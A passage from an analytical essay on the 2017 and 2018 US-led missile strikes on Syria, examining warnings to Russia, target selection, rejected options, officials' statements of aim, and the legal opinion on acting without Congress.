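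The disagreement over whether Russia was warned is partly about what counts as a warning. Dunford and Parly were probably describing the same messages. Dunford called them routine because they mentioned only airspace. Parly called them a warning because a competent listener would have understood them as one, and she was right about that. The American president had been promising missiles all week, so a Russian officer who heard in the middle of the night that the Americans needed a particular block of airspace would very likely have inferred that a strike was coming. But if Dunford described the messages correctly, they did not state this, so they do not count as pre-notification.

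The reference to "authorities in Moscow" is harder to reconcile with Dunford's statement. If an American official did advise the Russian government before the strike to keep its people out of danger, that was effectively a warning, and Dunford's statement was at best incomplete. The official who made the reference may have been loosely describing the calls from Qatar, or general diplomatic talk about chemical weapons, which came up later in the briefing. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

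Each account also favors the interests of whoever gave it. The Pentagon was legally barred from military cooperation with Russia and served a president who disliked giving notice. Parly wanted to show French voters that nobody was seeking a war, and Lavrov wanted to show that the Americans had respected Russian limits. The points on which the accounts agree therefore deserve the most trust. The military channels were busy before the missiles landed, and nobody, including Lavrov, claimed that Russia had received a list of targets.

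In 2018, most of the information may have passed from the Russians to the Americans. This would have protected Russian soldiers without revealing where the missiles would fall. But it would have reassured Russia less than the 2017 call did, because the United States would have disclosed almost nothing about its plans.

### A week of public threats

Russia could tell from public statements alone that an attack was likely. On Monday 9 April Trump said he would decide within a day or two. On Wednesday he said that missiles "will be coming", and the next day Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Vassily Nebenzia, said the immediate priority was "to avert the danger of war", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Ambassador Warns of ‘Danger of War’ with U.S. Over Syria* (2018). Macron and other Western leaders had also made their intentions plain before the allies struck on Friday evening,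 Washington time.

These statements worked as an unofficial warning, whatever Trump meant by them. They gave Russia days to prepare, while the calls in 2017 had given perhaps an hour and a half. But they were far vaguer than the calls and did not give the time, place or scale of the attack. They also reached Damascus at the same time as Moscow, so the United States could not protect Russians without also alerting Syrians.

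Trump's public threats before the 2018 strike were odd, because he had made surprise a theme of his election campaign. In 2016 he had mocked the announcement of an offensive against Islamic State in Mosul and asked, "Whatever happened to the element of surprise?", as The Intercept recalled after the Shayrat strike. McKenzie said the public build-up in 2018 had "no effect" on military planning. This is at least partly credible, because the threats did not reveal where the missiles would come from. Reporters had focused on the destroyer Donald Cook in the eastern Mediterranean, but it did not fire, and most of the ship-launched missiles came from the Red Sea and the Gulf.

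Syria and its allies reacted before the April 2018 strike. Suomenaro and Hesse (2018), in *Military Movements after the April 2018 Chemical Weapons Attack*, listed what they did between 8 and 12 April. The list was published before the strike, so hindsight did not shape it. Syrian and Russian aircraft left four air bases, including Shayrat, for better-defended airports at Latakia, Aleppo and Damascus. Officials reportedly told the Syrian army to evacuate people and equipment from bases across the country, and a military research site at Jamraya, outside the capital, was cleared out. Six Russian-made short-range air-defence systems arrived at an air base in Damascus and other sites in the city.

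Latakia's airport shares its runways with Russia's Khmeimim air base, so Syrian jets that moved there were parked beside Russian ones, in an area that any Russian map of red lines would have included. If an attacker promises to avoid a patron's bases, the client can shelter its forces there, and a few days' warning gives it time to move them.

### Did Russia alert Syria?

In 2017 most outsiders assumed that Russia had passed the American warning on to Syria. Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said in RUSI's *US and Russia clash over Trump's strike on Syria* (2017) that the Russians needed enough warning to get their own aircraft and people out, and that they would have told the Syrian air force immediately. The Intercept called it "inconceivable" that the departing Russians had kept quiet. Eyewitnesses said that Syrians had moved people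 and equipment off the base before the missiles arrived. Drone footage that Russia released suggested to some observers that crews had taken jets out of the concrete shelters the Americans were likely to hit.

The aircraft losses support the same conclusion. Russia's defence ministry said that the missiles destroyed six MiG fighters that were under repair and left other warplanes undamaged. If so, the only jets destroyed were ones that could not have been flown away. But the ministry had good reason to play down the attack, and in the same statement it claimed that only 23 of the 59 missiles had reached the base.

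At least six Syrian airmen still died, according to a Syrian military spokesman. Early reports suggested that the base's air-defence brigade had suffered most, and its crews might have stayed at their posts even if they knew a strike was coming. The deaths therefore do not show that Russia kept the strike secret from Syria, though they do suggest that any warning was late or incomplete. No known Russian or Syrian document settles the question. But the circumstantial case that Russia told Syria is good, because the Syrians would probably have asked why the Russians were packing up and leaving a shared base in the small hours.

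In 2018 a senior official in the alliance supporting Assad told Reuters that Russia had given "an early warning" and that all military bases had been empty for several days. SBS ran the Reuters report as *Bases evacuated on Russian warning*. If his dates were right, the warning cannot have come from any airspace call on the night of the strike. Russia may have passed on something it learned from its generals' contacts earlier in the week, or it may have told Damascus to take Trump seriously. The official was not a careful witness, since he also said that about thirty missiles had come in, when the American count was 105.

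McKenzie accepted that people might have left the three sites. The allies had chosen to strike at four in the morning partly because they were not trying to kill the staff. He said the damage to Syria came from losing material and equipment that was "not movable". The Syrian government had long known that the Americans were watching these buildings, but it could not move a laboratory or a production line in a week.

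This is reasonable up to a point, and it explains why the Pentagon could be relaxed about a week of threats that would have ruined an attack on aircraft. But Dunford said that Syria would lose years of research data, specialised equipment and expensive chemical ingredients, and Syria could have moved the data and chemicals beforehand even if the equipment was fixed in place. He said he knew of no specific Syrian action to move chemical weapons in the previous couple of days, but he did not rule it out. The White House officials on the next day's call said that Assad still had sarin, chlorine and munitions to deliver them.

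### When notice is worth the price

A government deciding whether to warn a patron is weighing the lives of the patron's soldiers, and what might follow from their deaths, against the damage that a warned enemy will avoid. Suppose, with invented figures, that without notice an attack has a 10 percent chance of killing Russians, and that notice cuts this to 1 percent. Suppose also that the notice lets the enemy save 30 percent of the target's value. The warning removes nine chances in a hundred of the bad outcome, and it pays when

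0.09 × (cost of Russian deaths) > 0.30 × (value of the target).

Dividing 0.30 by 0.09 gives about 3.3, so the United States should give notice if it thinks that killing Russians would harm it more than about 3.3 times as much as destroying the target would benefit it. A war with Russia would do far more harm than destroying an airfield would do good. Even if killing Russians led to war only one time in a hundred, that risk could account for most of the expected harm.

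Whether warning Russia is worthwhile depends on the target. The table uses the same method as before, again with invented figures. Each entry is the multiple of the target's value that the harm from Russian deaths must exceed for a warning to be worthwhile.

| | Notice saves the enemy 30% of the target | Notice saves the enemy 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Notice cuts the risk of Russian deaths from 10% to 1% | 3.3 | 0.6 |
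| Notice cuts the risk of Russian deaths from 1% to 0.1% | 33 | 5.6 |

Russians lived on the base at Shayrat, and the aircraft there could be flown away, so a specific warning could have saved Russian lives but also let the aircraft escape. If the Pentagon was correct that no Russians were close to the 2018 sites and that the important equipment could not be moved, a specific warning there would have saved fewer Russian lives but also let less equipment escape.

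On these numbers, the case for notice was only somewhat weaker in 2018 than in 2017, so they do not fully explain why the Pentagon was so keen to deny having given it. By Friday the president had given away most of the surprise, and Syria had spent the week evacuating. With a list of targets, Syrian officers would still have known which buildings to empty first and where to put their air defences. Bronk made a similar point about 2017, when the warning would also have given the defenders time to prepare. Launching cruise missiles from far away kept the danger to American crews small, but the missiles could still be shot down. The denial probably had a political motive as well, since critics had ridiculed the 2017 strike for being announced to Russia in advance.

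The warning also carried a risk, because Russia could have used the ninety minutes to switch on its air-defence systems and fire at the missiles. The United States accepted that risk in 2017 because it judged that a Russian commander who knew where the missiles were going would be less likely to shoot.

### Israel and the Il-20

Five months after the second strike, an Israeli raid showed the danger of giving Russia too little notice. On the evening of 17 September 2018, four Israeli F-16s attacked sites around Latakia, close to Khmeimim, the main Russian base. Syrian air defences fired back with old S-200 missiles, and one hit a Russian Il-20, a slow reconnaissance aircraft returning to the base. All fifteen men on board died.

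The Russian defence ministry said that Israel had given one minute's warning, too little to move the Il-20 to safety, and accused the Israeli pilots of using the plane as cover. Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the plane was hit, and that Syrian batteries had fired dozens of missiles in several directions over about forty minutes without checking for other aircraft.

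The Russian complaint is fair, although Russia's own timings complicate it. Russia says the raid began at 21:40 and the missile hit the Il-20 just before 22:03, which left more than twenty minutes to turn the aircraft away from the coast or tell the Syrians to stop shooting. But an hour's notice would very likely have saved the crew, because it is much easier to keep an aircraft on the ground or send it elsewhere before the firing starts than to bring it home during it.

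The Syrians had behaved in much the same way in April. McKenzie said that they had fired more than forty missiles in response to the American, British and French attack, most of them after the last explosion and many probably without guidance. A Russian aircraft over Damascus or Homs that night would have been in danger from its ally's missiles. By clearing the airspace, the Americans protected Russian crews from Syrian missiles as well as Western ones, without revealing any targets.

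Israel presumably kept its warnings short because the stored weapons it was attacking could be moved by truck. This time the arrangement went badly. Putin at first spoke of a chain of tragic chance events, and Russia did not retaliate against Israeli forces. But within a week Russia announced that it would send Syria more modern air-defence missiles, the S-300, whose sale it had called off in 2013 at Israel's request.

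## Targets and weapons: what was struck and what was left alone

Russian officers could judge how far the United States meant to go in Syria from what its missiles had hit, without relying on American statements. In 2017 the missiles hit a working air base that Russians shared with the Syrian air force, and in 2018 they hit three sites linked to chemical weapons, with no Russians known to be nearby.

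In military planning, a strike package is the set of weapons, launch platforms, supporting aircraft and targets in a single attack. A package can be better evidence of limited aims than a speech, because a government planning a long war would want its first missiles to make the next attack easier, for example by destroying radars and command bunkers. Both American packages left out most targets of this kind, but each included at least one.

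### One airfield in 2017

The destroyers Porter and Ross fired 59 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Shayrat from the eastern Mediterranean. They stayed outside every country's territorial waters, according to the White House letter informing Congress of the strike. The Pentagon listed the targets as aircraft, hardened aircraft shelters, fuel and supply stores, ammunition bunkers, air-defence systems and radars.

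The whole salvo was aimed at one airfield, Shayrat, where Votel said his command had chosen 59 locations and struck 57. *Mattis* (Cronk and Ferdinando, 2017) reports that he described the goal as eliminating the "airframes, equipment and fuel supplies" that let Syria launch attacks from the base, and that he said the United States had not deliberately targeted people. The day after the strike, officials had claimed that every missile hit a target. Votel gave his slightly lower figure four days later, and it is probably more accurate.

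McMaster said that planners had taken "great pains" to avoid the Russians at the airfield, but that no military operation came with guarantees. They had also tried not to hit what they believed was a store of sarin, in case the gas spread to civilians. The next day, senior officers told reporters that the United States had not been tracking Shayrat as an active chemical site, although chemical weapons had been kept there in the past. Ferdinando (2017), in *U.S. Strike Designed to Deter Assad Regime’s Use of Chemical Weapons*, quotes them as saying that the military still took precautions against an accidental release. The two accounts are consistent if planners knew of an old storage building but could not be sure it was empty.

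The United States therefore spared the part of the base most directly connected with the sarin attack. It had a good humanitarian reason, but a suspicious Russian could have wondered why a strike punishing that attack destroyed fuel tanks and left the sarin alone. McMaster explained the choice within two hours of the first impacts, which probably helped reduce such suspicion.

### Three sites in 2018

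A year later, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles. McKenzie gave the following breakdown at the U.S. Department of Defense briefing the next morning.

| Missile | Barzah research centre | Him Shinshar storage site | Him Shinshar bunker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk (US, from ships and a submarine) | 57 | 9 | 0 | 66 |
| JASSM (US, from bombers) | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
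| Storm Shadow (UK, from aircraft) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| SCALP (France, from aircraft) | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Naval cruise missile (France, from a frigate) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **76** | **22** | **7** | **105** |

Dunford said that Syria used the Barzah centre, in greater Damascus, to research, develop, produce and test chemical and biological weapons. The United States assessed that the storage site, west of Homs, was the main location of Syria's equipment for making sarin and its ingredients. The bunker was about seven kilometres from the storage site.

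Seventy-six missiles is a lot for Barzah, which McKenzie described as three buildings and a parking deck. He also said that Damascus had some of the most heavily defended airspace in the world and that the allies overwhelmed the defences by attacking from several directions. Planners presumably expected to lose some missiles and fired extra. The number of missiles is therefore a poor guide to the allies' aims, since a limited strike on a well-defended target can take more missiles than an ambitious strike on a poorly defended one.

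All the missiles were stand-off weapons, which crews fire from outside the reach of the target's defences. The cruiser Monterey and the destroyer Laboon launched 37 Tomahawks from the Red Sea, and the destroyer Higgins launched 23 from the northern end of the Gulf. Only nine of the 69 missiles fired from the sea came from the Mediterranean, six from the submarine John Warner and three from the French frigate Languedoc. Missiles coming from the south and east did not have to cross the coast where Russia had its bases. The launch positions may have been chosen for that reason, but one unnamed source gave Bloomberg a different one, as NDTV reported. The source said the destroyers Donald Cook and Winston Churchill went to the Mediterranean as decoys, to draw Russian and Syrian attention away from the ships that would fire.

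Two American B-1 bombers launched the JASSMs, in the missile's first use in combat. American fighters escorted the bombers to their launch point, and British and French fighters did the same for their own strike aircraft. Other fighters patrolled the region in case Syria or its allies retaliated, with tankers and electronic-warfare aircraft in support.

The missiles landed at four in the morning, when few people would be at work. Dunford said in CNN's *U.S. and Its Allies Attack Assad's Chemical Facilities* (2018) that planners had several chemical targets to choose from and had ruled out those where an attack was likely to kill civilians. At Shayrat in 2017, planners had tried to avoid hitting chemicals altogether, but in 2018 they did not. McKenzie said that Barzah had probably contained some chemical and nerve agents, and that the planners had modelled how a cloud might spread and chosen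 a form of attack to limit it.

### The plans that Trump did not choose

The US government has said very little on the record about the attacks it decided against. According to the White House transcript, McMaster told reporters on the night of the 2017 strike that Trump's advisers had discussed three options with the president, who had asked them to develop two. More detailed accounts come from unnamed officials, a journalist's book and Trump's contradictory remarks.

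Hours before the strike on Shayrat, two unnamed military officials described a much larger plan in The Intercept's *U.S. Weighs “Saturation Strike” Against Syrian Government in Response to Chemical Attack* (2017). Dozens of Tomahawks would have hit Syrian military targets, including airfields, and overwhelmed air-defence systems that Russians helped to maintain. Both officials thought this larger strike would probably kill Russian soldiers. They also said its aim was to limit Syrian air attacks on rebel positions, which would have meant intervening in the civil war.

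SBS's *Trump ordered Syria bombs before Xi dinner* carried a Reuters account of the final meeting. An unnamed official said the choice was between bombing several airfields and bombing only Shayrat. Mattis and McMaster argued that striking Shayrat would most clearly link the punishment to the nerve gas, and Trump chose it after hearing that it was best to keep Russian and Arab casualties low. Another official said the most aggressive option "on the shelf" was a "decapitation" strike on Assad's palace, though it is unclear whether anyone recommended it.

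According to Bob Woodward's book *Fear* (2018), Trump told Mattis by phone to kill Assad and much of the Syrian leadership. As the blog Informed Comment (2018) relays the passage, Mattis hung up and said, "We're not going to do any of that." In September 2018, Trump said nobody had ever discussed an assassination, Fox News reported. In 2020, he said Mattis had opposed killing Assad, which supports Woodward's main point, but by then Trump had fallen out with Mattis and was calling him a terrible general.

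The officials had described the larger plan in 2017 as using dozens of missiles, but the smaller attack that Trump ordered also used dozens. The planners seem to have limited the attack mainly by aiming all the missiles at one base. Anyone judging the strike while it was under way could therefore not have told from the number of launches which plan the president had picked.

The fullest account of the 2018 decision is the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Bowed to Pentagon Restraint on Syria Strikes* (Lubold and Nissenbaum, 2018), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the decision. According to a summary of the article by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, Mattis offered three options. The smallest covered a narrow set of chemical weapons targets. The middle one added suspected research facilities and military command centres. The largest, three times the size of the eventual strike,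 was meant to cripple Syria's armed forces while leaving Assad's political machinery alone, and it might have included Russian air defences. Trump approved a mixture of the first two. He had also asked his team to consider Russian and Iranian targets if necessary to reach Assad's military equipment, and Mattis pushed back.

Other newspapers gave roughly the same account. *Mattis Wanted Congressional Approval Before Striking Syria. He Was Overruled* (Cooper, 2018) cites unnamed officials who said Trump wanted a dramatic response and Mattis limited the strike to three targets where no Russian troops were in danger. A Washington Post reconstruction in Bangor Daily News (2018) also relies mostly on unnamed officials. In that account, Mattis and Dunford warned Trump about escalation with Russia and Iran, while John Bolton, who had become national security adviser that week, urged a meaningful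 show of force. The planners chose a mix of sea- and air-launched missiles partly to reduce the risk of unwanted escalation.

The accounts differ more on Trump's part in the decision. Bloomberg's source said that Trump had been shown five sets of targets, had asked his advisers to justify each one, and was particularly concerned about the risk of escalation by Russia. That seems inconsistent with pressing to hit Russian equipment, though he could have done both within a week. Macron told a French interviewer that he had persuaded Trump to limit the strikes to chemical weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *On Syria, Jim Mattis pushed Trump to the ‘Goldilocks zone’* (2018).

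Mattis contradicted part of this on the night of the strike. When a reporter asked about targets linked to Iran, he said that chemical weapons targets "were the only targets that we were examining". He may have been referring to the final list. He also had reason not to tell Moscow and Tehran that anybody had suggested bombing them. McKenzie refused to discuss the options. Shephard Media's *Pentagon denies Mattis wanted congress backed Syria strike* noted that the Pentagon publicly denied one part of Cooper's story, that Mattis had pressed Trump to go to Congress first.

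Larger plans very likely existed in both years, since several newspapers with different reporters described them and McMaster confirmed that there had been alternatives in 2017. Mattis probably argued for the narrower plans. The details are less certain, especially who suggested Russian targets and how seriously, because officials who admired Mattis had reason to present him as the man holding Trump back.

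These stories were only partly comforting for a Russian reader. They indicated that the Pentagon had worked to keep Russians out of danger, but also that the president might have accepted more risk, and that his restraint depended on a defence secretary he could dismiss. Most of them appeared after the missiles had landed. The exception was the report in The Intercept hours before the 2017 strike, which could only have alarmed Moscow because it described a plan likely to kill Russians.

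### Checking the package against the stated aim

An analyst in Moscow could have used the target lists and satellite pictures to check the American claim that each strike was only about chemical weapons. The 2017 strike fit that claim closely. The missiles hit only the base that US intelligence had identified as the source of the attack on Khan Shaykhun. McMaster said openly that the strike was not big enough to target every facility connected with chemical weapons.

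The 2018 targets were tied more closely to the type of weapon than to the attack on Douma. Officials on the White House call said witnesses had linked a helicopter seen over Douma to Dumayr airfield, but Dumayr was not among the three sites struck. Cooper adds that the missiles did not hit the military units that officials believed were responsible. One official on the call said, though, that the three sites belonged to the programme behind some of the weapons used in Douma. Dana White, the Pentagon's chief spokesperson, said the United States had targeted the means of delivery in 2017 and was now targeting research, development and storage. Concern for Russian soldiers may have been another reason to avoid Dumayr, since Russians were scattered around Syria's military bases, but no official gave this as a reason.

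This looser match made it harder to tell when the United States would be finished. The 2017 strike hit Shayrat, the base that had launched the attack, and left no obvious next target. After the 2018 strike, McKenzie said that the Syrian programme was larger than the three sites and that the allies "could have gone to other places". They could have kept striking the remaining sites for weeks and truthfully said each time that they were attacking chemical weapons.

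The 2018 target list included no air defences. A state that wants to fly aircraft over a country for months, as NATO did over Libya, usually starts by destroying the radars and missile batteries that could shoot them down. Syria fired more than forty missiles that night. When a reporter asked whether American forces had then attacked the launchers, Dunford said he was not aware of any such response. The electronic-warfare aircraft could have jammed Syrian radars, but only while they were nearby.

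The 2017 strike did hit air defences. Officials cited by Ferdinando said that it had destroyed surface-to-air missile systems at Shayrat. The United States could have targeted them to weaken the base it was punishing, or to open a small gap in Syria's defences that American aircraft could use the next night. The first explanation is much more convincing, because all 59 aim points were on the airfield. An air force preparing to operate over western Syria would have needed to hit radars and batteries in many other places, including around Damascus.

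Leaving air defences alone is weaker evidence of limited aims when the attacker uses stand-off weapons. The allies hit Barzah through some of the heaviest defences in the world without first destroying them, and could have fired another hundred missiles in the same way the next night. The 2018 strike was therefore good evidence that the United States was not about to start flying bombers over Damascus, but much weaker evidence that it would not fire more cruise missiles.

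Other possible targets were leaders and Russian forces. A reporter asked Mattis whether any of the strikes were meant to kill Assad, and he answered that the allies had not tried to broaden the targets beyond chemical weapons. The impacts support his answer, since no missile hit the palace, which stands alone on a hill west of central Damascus and would have been easy to find.

Before the impacts, a Russian radar operator could not have known which sites the missiles would hit. Most were heading for Damascus. A Tomahawk covers about fifteen kilometres a minute, so one aimed at Barzah would have looked much like one aimed at the palace until close to the end of its flight. Because all the missiles landed within a minute or two, this uncertainty was brief and Moscow learned the whole target list at once. If they had arrived over several hours, Russian commanders would have had to decide what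 to do while still guessing where the next one would fall.

In 2017 the Americans struck Shayrat, a base with Russians on it, and had to rely on accurate aim and the warning they had given over the deconfliction line to protect the Russians there. In 2018 Dunford said the planners had chosen targets specifically to reduce the risk of involving Russian forces, and AFP's *US-led strikes steer clear of Russian military* (2018) noted that the sites appeared to be well away from Russian people and equipment.

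### The command post and the forces still in range

One 2018 target does not fit easily with a purely chemical purpose. Dunford said that the bunker site held chemical weapons equipment and "an important command post", but he did not say what the post commanded. If it directed ordinary Syrian troops as well as the chemical programme, the allies had damaged Assad's ability to fight the civil war, whether they meant to or not.

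Later descriptions of the site were inconsistent. The next morning, McKenzie called it a bunker facility and did not mention the command post. The official report to Congress, as the Reiss Center on Law and Security records it, did not mention the post either. But the Justice Department's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities*, a legal opinion issued that May, mentions it again. The middle option in the Wall Street Journal's account included command centres, so the post may have been left over from that plan, though no source makes the connection. The post received only seven of the 105 missiles, or shared those seven with the equipment store, and striking one command post was much more limited than attacking Syria's whole command system.

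Forces that could carry out another attack also stayed nearby. In 2017 an unnamed official told Reuters the government had contingency plans for more strikes as early as the following night, and Votel said days later that his forces were still "appropriately postured" to respond. In 2018 the two destroyers that Bloomberg's source called decoys had not fired. Each could carry up to 90 Tomahawks, so together they could in principle have launched more missiles than the allies had just used. McKenzie said the protective fighters were still flying the next morning and that he expected the air defences to stay "robust for a while".

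The United States had a defensive reason to keep its ships and fighters in place, because about 2,000 American troops were in Syria and Russia had threatened to retaliate. Sending the ships and fighters away at once would have shown restraint but left those troops more exposed. A government would therefore have kept its forces in place on the first morning whether its aims were limited or much wider, so Moscow could infer very little about American aims from their presence.

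How much the package as a whole should have reassured Russia depends on how willing a United States with wider aims would have been to start so narrowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Russian analyst began by thinking there was a 20 percent chance of wider aims, and that a United States with limited aims would choose a package like this nine times out of ten. If one with wider aims would do so only three times in ten, the analyst's estimate should fall to

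(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 8 percent.

If a United States with wider aims would choose this package eight times in ten, seeing it should lower the estimate only slightly, to about 18 percent.

The lower figure seems closer for an air campaign to overthrow Assad. Firing 105 missiles at laboratories and storage sites would have been a strange way to begin one, because it would have put every Syrian radar crew on alert while leaving their equipment intact. The higher figure is closer for a series of missile attacks on chemical sites over several weeks. Such a series could have begun with these same three targets, and the ships needed to continue it were already in range.

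## The stated purpose and the promise to stop

Moscow could not tell from the choice of targets whether more missiles would follow on later nights, so American officials' statements mattered a lot. In both years the officials described narrow aims, but they also said things that made those aims sound wider, sometimes within the same hour.

### April 2017: a "singular" purpose

Trump announced the strike on Shayrat from his club in Florida. Beckwith (2017), in *Read President Trump's Remarks on the Syrian Missile Attack*, quotes him as calling it a "targeted military strike" and saying the United States had a vital interest in deterring the use of chemical weapons. He also called on "all civilized nations" to help end the "slaughter and bloodshed" in Syria. Hitting one airfield might discourage gas attacks, but this broader goal would have required ending the civil war.

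Later that evening Tillerson told reporters not to infer any change in "our policy or our posture" from the strike, according to the White House transcript. He said Washington hoped that the coalition would defeat Islamic State, that local ceasefires would allow refugees to go home, and that peace talks in Geneva would eventually lead to Assad's departure. The plan did not involve using American missiles to remove him.

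Haley told the Security Council on 7 April that the United States was "prepared to do more", Talking Points Memo reported. The next day, Trump told Congress in a letter published by the White House that the strike was meant to reduce Syria's ability to carry out chemical attacks and to dissuade it from trying. He added that the United States would take "additional action, as necessary and appropriate" to further its national interests.

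Three senior officials then gave interviews for the Sunday television programmes of 9 April. Tillerson told ABC that the strike "was related solely to" the gas attack and that there was "no change to our military posture" (Rossoll, 2017, *Secretary of State Rex Tillerson*). Haley said she could not see peace in the region with Assad in charge of Syria. McMaster said it was very hard to see how a political solution could come from keeping Assad's government. The Washington Times (2017) took this to mean that the administration's goals now included regime change. But McMaster had also said he was not claiming that "we are the ones who are going to effect that change".

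On 11 April Mattis gave the narrowest account of the strike's aim. "Right now, the purpose of the attack was singular," he said, adding that the strike was "not a harbinger of some change in our military campaign". He was confident that the situation would not spiral out of control. Sisk (2017), in Military.com's *Mattis: Cruise Missile Attack on Syria Was One-Off Mission*, also reports his warning that Syria would pay "a very, very stiff price" if it used chemical weapons again.

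These statements are consistent if one separates the American military's mission from the political outcome American officials wanted in Syria, a distinction McMaster made himself. But Moscow had heard that distinction before, over Libya. In March 2011 Obama said that Gaddafi should leave power but that removing him was not part of the military mission. Trump also faced some pressure at home to go further. Senator John McCain, who supported the strike, said that "a one-time deal" would not be productive.

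### April 2018: a "sustained" response and a "one-time shot"

The 2018 missiles hit Syria at about 9 p.m. Washington time, and Trump began speaking a minute later. He said the purpose was to deter the production, spread and use of chemical weapons. According to the White House transcript, he said the United States was "prepared to sustain this response" until Syria stopped using them. Listeners in Moscow could reasonably have expected several more nights of bombing. But Trump also said that America did not want an indefinite presence in Syria and looked forward to bringing its troops home, which suggested that he was not starting a war against Assad.

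The British prime minister, Theresa May, issued a statement shortly afterwards. The Washington Examiner's *Theresa May* (2018) quotes her as saying that the operation was "not about regime change" and was a limited strike that would not further escalate tensions.

Mattis and Dunford met reporters at around ten o'clock. The first question was whether Trump's words meant operations would continue. Mattis said this depended on whether Assad used chemical weapons again, "but right now this is a one-time shot". Dunford said the military had finished with its assigned targets. When a reporter suggested that "this wave of airstrikes is over", he repeated her words and confirmed it, according to the CNN transcript.

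For about fifty minutes after Trump finished speaking at 9:09, the most authoritative American statement left open how long the operation would last. Russian commanders had to decide during that time whether to respond. Trump could have said that the attack was ending, because the missiles had already landed or were just about to when he spoke, but Russia did not hear this until his defence secretary said it.

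The next morning a reporter at the Pentagon asked about the difference. She said Mattis had spoken of "a single strike at this time", and Dana White replied that the operative words were "at this time". White said that what happened next had everything to do with the Assad regime. Mattis had actually said "right now", which means much the same, but he had stressed "one-time shot", and White stressed the qualification instead.

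Trump had tweeted "mission accomplished" that morning, and reporters asked White how that fitted with possible future strikes. She said the missiles had hit their targets. According to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, another reporter then asked whether anyone could yet know that a mission to deter Assad had succeeded. White did not really answer. Officials had described the strike both as a mission to destroy three sites, which ended when the sites were destroyed, and as a mission to deter, which had no obvious end, so they could call it both finished and unfinished on the same day.

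Scott Horsley called the gap between the president and the Pentagon "an interesting sort of disconnect" in a broadcast carried by Central Florida Public Media (2018). On that afternoon's call with reporters, a White House official tried to reconcile the two by saying that the sustained campaign would use diplomatic and economic measures as well as military ones. This was a fair reading of the speech, since Trump had mentioned all three just before he promised to sustain the response. On the same call, however, an official said that Syria must destroy its remaining stockpile, dismantle its whole programme and cooperate fully with inspectors "before our collective mission here is done". Trump had asked only that Syria stop using chemical weapons. In less than a day, the White House had added a much larger demand, the kind of growth in aims that Schelling warned about.

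The Americans also reassured Russia in private. Eric Pahon, a Pentagon spokesman, told Army Times (2018) that in the week before the strike they had used the deconfliction line to say that "we do not seek conflict with the Russians or the regime". This message went beyond flight safety to American aims. It may have reassured Russia, but the part about "the regime" would have been hard to believe once missiles were hitting Syrian government buildings.

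At a press conference on 14 April, May again denied seeking regime change, but she also said that the strikes should warn Russia about its own use of chemical weapons, according to AOL's *Syrian air strikes are a warning to Russia* (2018). She meant the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury the month before. In 2017 Mattis had taken care to say that the strike was not a message to the Russian military. May's remark gave Russia more reason to treat the 2018 attack as aimed partly at itself.

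Britain also described its purpose a little differently. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018) said that the strikes were about "alleviating further humanitarian suffering" as well as upholding the ban on chemical weapons. Most of the suffering in Syria came from ordinary bombs and shells, so the humanitarian aim could have justified a far longer campaign, but the same document ruled out intervening in the civil war.

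### Why the limits also mattered in Washington

American officials also had a domestic legal reason to stress the limits of the 2018 strikes. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Trump had not asked Congress for authorisation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, defended his decision in an opinion dated 31 May 2018. The office said it had given the same advice before the strikes.

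The opinion addresses whether the president could reasonably find that the strikes served important national interests, and whether their expected "nature, scope and duration" would amount to a war. The interests it names are regional stability, preventing a worse humanitarian disaster, and deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons. A military operation is likely to count as a war only if it involves long and substantial fighting, usually with American personnel at significant risk for much of that time.

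The 2018 strike was an easy case under this test. The United States sent no ground troops, and none of its aircraft entered Syrian airspace. The president picked three targets connected with one weapons programme. The operation took several hours, and the attack itself took a few minutes. The opinion quotes Mattis's "one-time shot" as evidence that the mission was limited.

The lawyers also considered whether a small strike might lead to a larger conflict with Syria, Russia or Iran. They wrote that the government had advised them this was unlikely, and they pointed to the choice of targets, the early-morning timing and the use of the deconfliction line. The precautions meant to avoid a fight with Russia therefore also supported the argument for acting without Congress, and on this reasoning a president who takes more of them can do more without a vote.

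Officials would have wanted to call the strike short and narrow for legal reasons even if they had larger plans, so an outsider has some reason to discount what they said. But the legal argument might also have held them to their word. If the law allowed the president only one brief strike, a second week of bombing would have put him in obvious legal trouble, and that risk would have made his public statements more credible.

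But the Justice Department set the limit much higher. It listed earlier operations that, in its view, had not needed approval from Congress, including two years of enforcing a no-fly zone in Bosnia, a plan to send up to 20,000 troops to Haiti, and the opening air campaign in Libya in 2011, which used more than 600 missiles and guided bombs. It noted that the planned Haitian operation had aimed to change the country's government. By this standard Trump could have bombed Syria for weeks without asking Congress, so the opinion would have given Russia little reassurance that the strikes would stay limited.

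Jack Goldsmith, who once led the office that wrote the opinion, called its view of presidential power "extraordinarily broad". But he also argues in *The New OLC Opinion on Syria Brings Obama Legal Rationales* (2018) that the opinion follows straightforwardly from ones written under Obama. If so, it is weak evidence of what Trump in particular intended.

The opinion's evidence is also selective. It defends advice given before the strikes partly by quoting what Mattis, Dunford and McKenzie said after them. It cites Trump's speech of 13 April on the horror of chemical weapons but omits the statement least consistent with a short operation, that he was prepared to "sustain this response".

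A vote in Congress to authorise one attack on chemical weapons sites would have been a much stronger signal to Moscow. To go further, Trump would have had to win another vote or openly defy Congress. But a vote would have taken time, and Congress might have refused. In 2017 Russia had even less basis for judging US aims because, according to WRAL's *Trump Had Power to Attack Syria Without Congress, Justice Dept. Memo Says*, the administration never publicly explained the legal basis for the Shayrat strike.

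### What would bring another strike

The United States could say without contradiction that it was finished and that it would strike again if Assad launched another chemical attack. In effect, it was promising to leave him alone if he gave up chemical attacks. As Schelling argued, deterrence needs both the threat and the assurance. But the promise works only if everybody knows what would break it, and American officials would not specify what would.

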